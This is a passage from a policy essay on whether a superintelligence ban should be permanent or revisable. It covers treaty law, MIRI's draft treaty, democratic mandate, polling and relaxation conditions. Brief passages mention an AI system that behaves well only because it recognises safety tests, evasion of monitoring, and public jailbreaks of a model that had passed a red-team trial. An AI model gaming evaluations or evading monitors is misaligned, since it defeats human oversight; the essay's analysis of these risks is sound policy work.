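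A superintelligence ban is nowhere near this status, as legislators have only begun to propose national bans. The example of nuclear weapons is discouraging. In 1996, half a century after Hiroshima, the International Court of Justice found no comprehensive and universal ban on their use, let alone a peremptory one. The nuclear powers have stayed out of the 2017 treaty that prohibits the weapons. If the United States and China also rejected a superintelligence ban, it would be difficult to call the states that accepted it representative.

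Even a treaty that let states withdraw could help a norm against superintelligence develop. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lets its parties leave every five years, but the prohibition of genocide is peremptory, so a state that left the convention would still be bound by it. Governments accept that genocide is wrong whatever the circumstances, whereas most supporters of a ban on superintelligence think it is too dangerous for now. A government that expects to permit superintelligence once engineers have made it safe has not accepted that nobody may ever build it.

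In *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns*, the lawyer Bertrand Ramcharan argues that threats to the planet's survival call for "instant *jus cogens*". A ban on superintelligence would be an obvious candidate. But a *jus cogens*, or peremptory, norm can bind states that reject it only because almost all other states have accepted it. An instant norm would lack that support, so some governments would in effect be making law for the rest and for everybody's descendants.

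The existing norms would be easier to apply to what people do with a superintelligence. A government that used one to conquer its neighbours would already violate the ban on aggression and the right of self-determination. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, suggests that governments consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks to build a superintelligence at humanity's expense. This offence would not cover someone who had found a safe method, so it could remain in force even after such a discovery. But it would do less to prevent an accident, since most developers do not intend any harm.

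### MIRI's exit clause

Article XV of MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, gives the agreement unlimited duration but lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording comes from earlier arms treaties, but the 12-month notice period is longer than in most of them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes six months' notice and would require the state to name the extraordinary events. MIRI's clause does not require any explanation, which is a strange omission, because publicly stated reasons would help other governments respond and help the country's own voters judge the decision.

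The most unusual part of MIRI's clause is what the departing state must do during those 12 months. It must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also either transfer its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips to approved control outside its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. The drafters acknowledge that these requirements go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

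A state that left would therefore be less free than one that stayed, since members may keep using their chips under supervision. It would escape the meetings and inspections but still be subject to the ban. Article XV would not help a later government that wanted to build a superintelligence. That government would have to persuade the treaty's executive council, which can amend the agreement by consensus. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so most of the governments bound by the ban could not revise it themselves.

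If a former member tried to build a superintelligence anyway, Article XII would let the others respond with cyberattacks, chip seizures or, as a last resort, military strikes. MIRI cites as precedent the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because North Korea is a member of the United Nations, whose charter gives the Council authority over threats to peace. A coalition of states has no such authority over a country that has left its treaty. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations for outsiders without their consent.

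Article XII could endanger the whole agreement. It treats a strike on a developing project as pre-emptive self-defence, and the parties agree not to regard such strikes as aggression. But the prohibition of aggression is a peremptory norm, so states cannot set it aside by agreement. Many governments and lawyers reject the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent. If a court agreed with them and found that Article XII authorised aggression, the whole treaty would be void, because Article 44 of the convention does not let a court save the rest. MIRI's drafters could reduce this risk by leaving military action to the Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

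### One state's exit and everyone's protection

There are good reasons to let states leave. A government with no lawful way out may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. When a government gives formal notice, the other members at least know it is leaving. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. Finke would omit the right to withdraw, however, if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Four months might let a frightened government keep up with an outside state, but it would give the other members little time to persuade that government to stay.

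An exit right also seems to respect later generations, since the people of 2060 can reject what the people of 2026 agreed. But governments exercise that right, and not always with their citizens' approval. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress. Even if every American voter supported leaving a superintelligence ban, voters in Brazil and Kenya would have no say. They would face much the same danger as Americans, because a superintelligence built in one country could end self-government everywhere. Poland's landmines, by contrast, mainly threaten people near its border.

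Later generations' claim to decide for themselves is therefore a poor argument for letting one state leave the treaty and build superintelligence. The people of 2060 share that claim, and a government that acted alone would take the decision away from the rest of its generation.

If states had no right to withdraw and only unanimous consent could end the treaty, one government could keep the ban in force against the wishes of all the others, however safe superintelligence had become. It might do so out of caution or to win concessions in return for its vote.

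A state that wrongly left a ban on superintelligence would probably do more harm than one that wrongly vetoed lifting it, because other states could keep negotiating with the government that was blocking the change. That justifies denying a single state the right to leave and build, but not giving every state a permanent veto. A treaty could let a large majority of its parties lift the ban, as the Antarctic protocol partly does after 2048, while keeping any state that left earlier bound not to build. Later governments could then end the ban together, but no single government could leave and build.

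## Whose agreement would a permanent global ban need?

Nearly 200 governments could sign a treaty against superintelligence without asking most of the people it would bind. Some of them hold no free elections, and none answers to anyone who will be born in 2090. A vote could not settle whose agreement counts, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote.

### Who should have a say?

In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin starts from the common view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If a village votes to dam a river, farmers downstream lose water, and it seems unfair to leave them out because they live outside the village. But whom a decision affects depends on its outcome. If the villagers reject the dam, the farmers lose nothing. Goodin concludes that the principle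 must cover everyone any possible outcome might affect, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

That is hard to accept for most decisions, but easier for superintelligence, since a machine built in one country could kill or enrich people in every country. However, the principle also covers people who do not exist yet. About 130 million babies are born each year, so by about 2090 more people will have been born under a ban passed in 2026 than were alive when it passed. If all of them counted equally, the unborn would outvote the living, and nobody knows how they would vote. Nobody could list these voters before the living made their choice, because that choice would affect who is born (the non-identity problem).

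Under a rival principle, only people bound by a rule get a say in it. The American political scientist Robert Dahl defended a version of this principle in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). The principle explains why Canadians have no vote in American elections, although American interest rates affect them. On this view, everyone living under a worldwide ban would have a claim to a say in it, including people in 2100 if officials were still enforcing it. But the principle also has a strange result. If the United States let a company build a superintelligence, Kenyans would have no claim to a say in that decision, even though the machine might kill them, because no American law would bind them.

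People living in 2100 could decide whether to keep a revisable ban, but an irrevocable one would bind them without giving them a say. Goodin suggests that when giving outsiders a vote is impractical, voters should accept limits on what they may do to those outsiders, or compensate them. Nobody could compensate people after extinction, and money would not restore later voters' power to decide. His suggestion therefore counts against both building an uncontrollable machine and making a ban irrevocable.

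### Would later people have agreed?

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give if somebody could ask them. Unlike tacit consent, it does not depend on anything they have done, so it could cover the unborn. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious crash victim relies on it. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in 1793, arguing that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it.

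Supporters of a ban sometimes treat the supposed interests of countries that have not agreed to one as a substitute for their agreement. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing a technology that could overpower every government. Miotti would let the treaty's members use export controls and sanctions to deter outsiders. The claim about interests is very plausible when applied to extinction, and just as plausible for people not yet born. Almost anyone alive in 2150 would be glad that people in 2026 had not run a serious risk of killing everybody.

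Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value. That would not entitle anyone to buy it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, people who would have accepted a ban on the evidence of 2026 might reject it in 2150, after learning how to control a superintelligence.

The surgeon's authority has the same limit. She may operate while her patient is unconscious, but once he wakes she has to ask him about further treatment. People living in 2150 will be able to speak for themselves, so what legislators in 2026 imagined they would say will no longer matter much. Hypothetical consent is a good reason to protect later people until they can decide, but it would support an irrevocable ban only if they would agree never to decide the question themselves.

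### Where could a mandate come from?

A national legislature has the clearest authority, though only over its own country. Congress can forbid American companies to build superintelligence, but it can only ask Brazil to forbid its own companies. The American bill to ban superintelligence would also direct the government to seek international agreements against it, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Even at home, a legislature may have a weak mandate. Labour won almost two-thirds of the seats in the House of Commons in 2024 with about 34 per cent of the vote. Most Britons accept the resulting laws anyway, partly because they can elect a different Parliament to repeal them, which they could not do with an irrevocable ban.

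A treaty covers more countries than a statute, but voters may have less influence over it. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. In Britain, the government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may then ratify it without a vote unless MPs or peers object. A treaty with no exit clause could therefore bind Britain more firmly than a statute would, with less debate beforehand.

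A referendum would let voters decide on a ban directly. In November 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, not to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and parliament banned nuclear power the following month. Later parliaments could have repealed the ban but strengthened it instead. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, so a new generation of voters had a say. An irrevocable ban could rest on a majority as small as Austria's and would not allow a second vote. Nobody has held a worldwide referendum, and an honest one would need the help of governments that do not let their own citizens vote freely.

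A global citizens' assembly, chosen by lottery and given time to learn about the subject, could avoid some of these difficulties. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly on climate change drew 100 locations at random, weighted by population. Local groups found several willing people near each location, and a second lottery picked one person for each. The 100 members met online for 68 hours and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, but no government had to act on it.

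The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such assemblies the final decision, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they had not chosen and could not remove. Ireland avoided this problem by using an assembly for advice. Its 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law, and voters decided in a 2018 referendum. A global assembly could likewise give useful advice on superintelligence, but all its members would still belong to the generation alive in 2026.

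Near-universal agreement among states would be the strongest mandate international law can offer. Such agreement is possible, since every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. But this method counts governments rather than people, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same weight as India.

Superintelligence is very far from that kind of agreement. Aguirre (2026) notes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that 22 countries adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control. That is about one UN member in nine, and the declaration asks for much less than a ban. In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the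 lawmakers want the prime minister to build "a coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could bind its members, but their agreement would give it no authority over countries that did not join.

### A council of two governments

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims for worldwide membership, although only the United States and China would initially sit on its executive council. The council could amend the treaty and veto the technical staff's proposals, and it would choose the head of that staff. It could invite other countries to join its debates but not to vote. The drafters argue that an agreement is easier to adapt if few governments have to approve changes, and they expect the council to grow.

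The council would have direct power over other countries. A university in Nairobi would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before training a model above the treaty's monitoring threshold. Sixteen advanced chips could reach that threshold in about a week. If Kenya stayed out of the treaty, members would try to deny it large clusters of such chips. The drafters expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all states, including reluctant ones, with sanctions if necessary. Under the law of treaties, the threat of force voids a state's agreement, but economic pressure generally doesn't. Kenya's signature would therefore be valid, but it would be weak evidence that Kenyans had freely accepted the ban.

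MIRI compares its council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has 35 members, most of them elected by the agency's member states. About four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China. Only Americans, about 4 per cent of the world's people, could vote out a government on MIRI's council.

The arrangement can reasonably be defended as an emergency measure. The United States and China are the countries most likely to build a superintelligence, and they don't need Kenya's permission to stop themselves. If they stopped, Kenyans would be safer. But the council would also decide when the danger had passed. The draft suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record of solving safety problems over several years and a globally monitored development project. If the two governments wrongly decided that the world had met those conditions,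 or wrongly refused to lift the ban, everyone else would bear the consequences without having had a vote.

### What do people say they want?

In Hardin's release, Anthony Aguirre says that his institute asked humanity about superintelligence, "and they think it's unacceptable", but the institute had surveyed only 2,000 adults in the United States.

The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed Americans online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It defined superhuman AI for them as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent thought either that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should wait until somebody had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted companies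 to develop it "as quickly as possible", which the institute treats as support for the status quo.

The 64 per cent combines two groups who disagree about whether a ban should be permanent. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The other 34 per cent or so would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. But Hardin's release presents all 64 per cent as willing to wait for scientific agreement. It also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure includes about 11 per cent who would let companies develop it through normal business processes, and everyone who had no clear view.

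Pollsters asked Americans related questions several times in 2026. The table includes results from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The progressive news site Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress survey on the Sanders–Casar bill. Mousicos (2026) reported another survey, by Bryson Gillette, in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

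| Source and date of poll | Sample | Position | Support | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% | Permanent |
| Bryson Gillette, same poll | 2,000 adults | Develop it only after confirming control and safety | About 34% | Until safe |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | Until safe |
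| AI Policy Institute, same poll | 1,007 likely voters | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, rather than have no regulation | 63% | Until safe |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% | Both |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% | Not stated |
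| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% | Until safe |

Most of this support is for waiting. The Data for Progress result is the best evidence of support for a permanent ban, but the question combined the ban with a popular temporary pause, and some voters may have accepted the ban to get the pause. Even people who say "never" may only be giving their own opinion, and these results don't show that they would stop later voters from deciding differently.

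Poll answers also depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory safety standards as the alternative to a ban, rather than no regulation, only 21 per cent chose a ban on more powerful systems. Quinnipiac found that 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, more than wanted them to stop, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a similar result. Most people also do not vote on this issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters who thought the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future, but who ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

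Young voters would live longest under a ban, and they are the least worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Even among the young, concern was more common than excitement, so they might well support a ban. But if political power should be proportional to what people have at stake, as the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed, a poll that counts every adult equally gives the young too little weight.

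Polls about superintelligence come mostly from the United States and Britain. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. International surveys are usually about AI in general. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 80 per cent in Indonesia and 39 per cent in the United States. These figures show that it is risky to assume the rest of the world shares American opinion. They don't show that Chinese or Indonesian people would oppose a ban, because people can like chatbots and still fear superintelligence.

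### Can anyone speak for the unborn?

A commissioner for future generations can make legislators think harder about them, but can't consent to a ban on their behalf, because the living appoint the commissioner and can abolish the post. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies, reviews their decisions and publishes recommendations, but cannot veto anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway near Newport. The Welsh first minister cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and the damage to the environment. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner in 2001 who could ask for time to comment on bills, but did not replace him when his term ended in 2006.

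The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues in Japan have asked ordinary people to speak for later generations, an approach they call Future Design. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, groups of three chose between two options, one of which paid them more but left less money for later groups. When no one represented the later groups, 28 per cent of groups chose the option that left more for them. When one of the three members was assigned to speak for the later groups, 60 per cent did.

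The town of Yahaba tried something similar in 2015. Some residents discussed its future as themselves, while others imagined that they were living there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated a joint list of priorities, and more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the second group. This is encouraging, but the approach may not work everywhere. In a related experiment in Dhaka, Bangladesh, appointing a representative for the future seems to have made little difference.

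In the laboratory, everyone knew that later groups would want more money. Someone representing the people of 2060 would have a much harder job, because those people could suffer from a reckless launch or from the lack of a cure. The representative would have no better evidence about either danger than anyone else in 2026. But she might find it easier to say whether the people of 2060 should be able to reconsider the ban. It is hard to imagine why she would ask the living to take that power away, unless she thought the people of 2060 would be unusually reckless.

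### Does building superintelligence need a mandate too?

The unborn have agreed to neither a ban nor superintelligence. If a decision that affects everyone needs everyone's agreement, the companies trying to build superintelligence have a weaker case than the legislators trying to stop them. Voters elected the legislators and can remove them, but nobody elected the companies, and in Mousicos's report most American voters oppose what they are doing. The lack of a worldwide mandate for a ban is therefore a poor reason to let the companies continue.

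Many people would reply that stopping someone needs more justification than leaving them alone. John Stuart Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that the burden of proof lies with "those who are against liberty". People start businesses and publish discoveries without asking for humanity's consent, and the printing press was introduced without a referendum. Unlike a company, a government that passes a ban also claims the right to tell other people what to do and to imprison anyone who disobeys.

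Mill's presumption is a good one for printing presses, but he never thought it covered acts that seriously endanger other people. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred a formal review of AI, like the one for new drugs, over a lighter approach by 68 per cent to 20. Allowing superintelligence to be built also relies on force, because the police would arrest neighbours who broke into a laboratory to stop a machine they believed would kill them.

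As long as developers cannot show that they could control a superintelligence, they should have to justify building one, and a legislature doesn't need the whole world's agreement to stop them within its own borders. If engineers in 2100 had strong evidence that they could control one, supporters of the ban would have to justify keeping it. If the ban were irrevocable, they would never have to, because it would remain in force whatever the evidence.

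## Can a ban stay open to revision and still protect?

The next parliament can correct a wrong decision to keep a superintelligence ban, but perhaps not a wrong decision to lift it. Supporters of a revisable ban therefore have to win every time it is reconsidered, which makes the ban only about as safe as the least careful decision anyone will ever make about it.

A parliament that regretted repealing the ban could restore it before developers built superintelligence. But developers might need only months, especially if they had prepared in advance. Unless the law lifts the restrictions in stages, legislators should treat a vote to repeal the ban as final.

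### Ten generations of decisions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence would be catastrophic for the next ten generations, and that each generation has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly lifting the ban. The chance that all ten keep the ban is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 40 per cent.

Generations may differ greatly in how careful they are. If nine of them each had a 1 per cent chance of error and one, perhaps in the middle of a war, had a 40 per cent chance, the chance of at least one error would be about 45 per cent. Making the other nine infallible would reduce it only to 40 per cent. The procedure for lifting a ban should therefore be designed for the least careful generation.

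If lifting the ban took two independent votes, each with the original 5 per cent chance of error, both would go wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the risk over ten generations would fall to about 2.5 per cent. But the second vote would also make it harder to lift the ban when it should be lifted. If superintelligence became safe and each vote had a 50 per cent chance of recognising it, a generation would lift the ban only 25 per cent of the time. On average, the ban would end in the fourth generation after superintelligence became safe instead of the second, a delay of about 50 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

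In practice, the two assemblies' votes would be correlated. The same party may control both assemblies, the same companies lobby them, and their members mostly rely on the same experts. If a dangerous system behaved well only because it recognised the safety tests, it would fool the second assembly as easily as the first. If the second assembly repeats the first's mistake half the time, the risk of a mistaken repeal over ten generations is about 22 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent if the votes were independent. The second assembly would also be less likely to block a justified repeal, because it would agree with the first more often.

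A two-thirds rule does not protect against shared mistakes, since a false safety report can mislead two-thirds of a legislature about as easily as half. An election between the votes replaces some members but leaves the evidence unchanged. It would probably help more if a second laboratory, preferably in a rival country, repeated the safety tests by its own methods before the second vote.

### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does?

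The table compares five ways to end a ban. In practice a law could combine several of them.

| Design | Who decides | Evidence required | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Nobody, unless a legislature passes a new ban | None | The ban ends |
| Periodic renewal | The legislature, on fixed dates | A review, if the law requires one | The ban ends |
| Supermajority to lift | A large majority of legislators | None | The ban continues |
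| Votes in two successive legislatures | Legislators before and after an election | None, though more may arrive between the votes | The ban continues |
| Stated safety conditions | Whoever certifies them, then usually the legislature | Whatever the conditions specify | The ban continues |

The last column matters most, because legislatures often fail to act. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004, although polls suggested that most Americans wanted to keep it, and Congress has not managed to restore it. If a superintelligence ban lapsed in the same way, Congress might not have time to try to restore it.

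A ban that needs regular renewal can last a long time, but renewal doesn't guarantee that lawmakers give it much thought. Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly renewed a clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to create gene-edited babies. The clause is part of a large annual spending bill. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later.

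A legislature could avoid the risk of a lapse by scheduling votes on repeal and keeping the ban in force unless one passes. New York's constitution requires the state to ask voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise it. In 2017 more than four in five said no, and the constitution stayed in force. A superintelligence ban could similarly require a vote on repeal every ten years, which no committee could block. That would answer much of Jefferson's complaint about obstruction without setting an expiry date for developers to prepare for.

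A supermajority rule and a second vote both keep the ban in force by default, but they treat a lasting majority differently. Suppose that for 30 years, 55 per cent of legislators wanted to lift the ban. A two-thirds rule would block them the whole time. A rule requiring two votes with an election between them would delay them by a few years and give everyone else time to find a mistake.

### Finke's relaxation conditions

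A relaxation condition is a test written into an agreement that loosens the agreement's limits once the test is met. Finke observes that most proposed limits on AI are meant to end eventually, but that few people have studied how that would happen.

Finke looked for models in START, which covered long-range nuclear weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol, and the nuclear non-proliferation and prohibition treaties. None sets a specific test for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly concern states that want to leave before then. The naval treaty is an interesting comparison because it limited the size and guns of warships that nobody had yet built. After a fixed minimum period, a single government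 could end it for everyone on two years' notice, as Japan did in the 1930s.

Finke then imagines that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and to raise the cap in steps. A good condition for raising it would meet four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** it tracks whether the dangers have really fallen, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper or opponents are trying to block it.
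- **Verifiability:** every government can tell whether somebody has met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** governments keep a plausible way out if they change their minds about AI.
- **Precedent:** something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect AI to make them much richer. A government that expected little benefit would care less about accuracy, since it would lose little if the cap stayed too long. Finke grades seven options as follows.

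| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A single global project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
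| Conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgments, and some are debatable. A medium grade for the absence of incidents seems generous, because a decade without incidents from weak systems is little evidence about strong ones. Finke makes this point too, and adds that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. A global project has a different weakness, because if the cap could rise only after a particular state joined, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out.

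Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. Finke uses the term for both safety research and society's ability to cope with more capable AI, for example through plans for mass unemployment. But nobody yet knows how to turn it into a test. Finke therefore recommends a first phase of five years, with the limits already in force, during which a new organisation works out the conditions. These must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, and the governments must accept them. If the governments can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

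The idea adapts the ozone convention of 1985, which committed states to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for later. This is sensible because later generations will know more, and it doesn't bind them to a safety test guessed at in 2026.

The default is less convincing. If the governments agreed on neither conditions nor an extension, the limits would presumably lapse, so a government that wanted to race could end them by refusing every proposal. Finke acknowledges a similar problem with fixed time limits, which give lobbyists a date to target. Keeping the limits until the governments agreed on conditions would be safer, but a government that liked the limits could then refuse every condition, and the first phase might never end. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of governments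 approve the move to the next phase, which would make either kind of obstruction harder.

### Who certifies a consensus?

The Future of Life Institute's statement sets two tests for lifting a ban, broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. To apply the first, legislators would have to decide which scientists counted and how many had to agree. Their choice of experts could determine the answer. Many of the people who know most about AI own shares in the companies that want to build superintelligence. After 40 years of a ban, the remaining experts might mostly be people who had entered the field because they thought superintelligence was dangerous.

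The required consensus is also unusual, since it concerns how well people will build something that doesn't exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Many of that 38 per cent would have to change their minds before anyone could call the consensus broad.

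Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the limits. Governments might reject its answer because they worried about different dangers or were willing to take more risk. Finke suggests that the council instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system meets its safety requirements or explain everything it produces in terms people understand.

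Narrower tests are easier to check, but developers can pass one without having made a system safe. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. If passing the original trial had been enough to loosen the limits, they would have been loosened too early.

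A test can also be impossible to pass. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power stations until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Almost 50 years later, the commission had still not made that finding. The obstacles were political as well as technical. Congress had chosen a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but Nevada's politicians fought the plan and the federal government abandoned it. Ending California's ban had therefore come to depend partly on politicians whom Californians could not vote out.

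Wisconsin passed a similar law in 1983 and repealed it in 2016, although the country still had no permanent disposal site. Its legislators had decided that the lack of one no longer justified the ban, and they could act on that judgment because the requirement was part of an ordinary statute.

A superintelligence ban could also prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many, so researchers could not train a new system on that scale. They could still study existing models, and the treaty allows governments to change the threshold. But if governments never raised it, scientists might never learn enough about more capable systems to agree that superintelligence could be built safely.

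Public buy-in poses a similar problem, because people often accept a technology only after they have seen it work. Many Americans objected to in vitro fertilisation before the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978. In a Gallup poll a few weeks later, about 60 per cent were in favour. A ban on superintelligence would prevent any such demonstration. Supporters of lifting it would have to rely on forecasts and on weaker systems, and voters might reasonably find neither reassuring.

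Still, the test of public support has an advantage over the scientific one, because a referendum can settle it without a panel of experts. If a law defined strong buy-in as a yes vote in two referendums some years apart, everyone would know whether the public had agreed. Without such a definition, officials could choose whichever poll suited them.

### Limits that move

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the systems do.

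The proposal sets conditions for relaxing a ban but doesn't include a ban. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But a limit that moves whenever the companies think they are ready would not restrain them much.

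OpenAI suggests measuring AI progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist argues that AI's many abilities come mostly from predicting text, and he publishes OpenAI's own scores so that others can compare theirs. On Finke's criteria, perplexity looks fairly verifiable because it is a number, but its accuracy as a measure of progress is the main point in dispute.

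Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the second, reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems by trial and reward.

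The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, compared with o3's 149. A cap on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. He thinks a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce systems with unintended aims. He would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

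Others have found similar problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores show little difference in the first stage of training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capability at the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

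*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Kaplan's worries, that companies could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train models. When the cap rose, they might advance much further than anyone had planned. Raising limits in steps is safest if each step is small enough for people to notice trouble and stop, but better training methods could turn a small step into a large one.

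If experts dispute a measure within two weeks of its publication, a superintelligence ban should let people replace its measure later rather than fix one for a century. But a government could then quietly lift the ban by choosing a more lenient measure. Any change that would allow more capable systems should therefore go through the full procedure for lifting the ban, while officials could tighten the measure more quickly.

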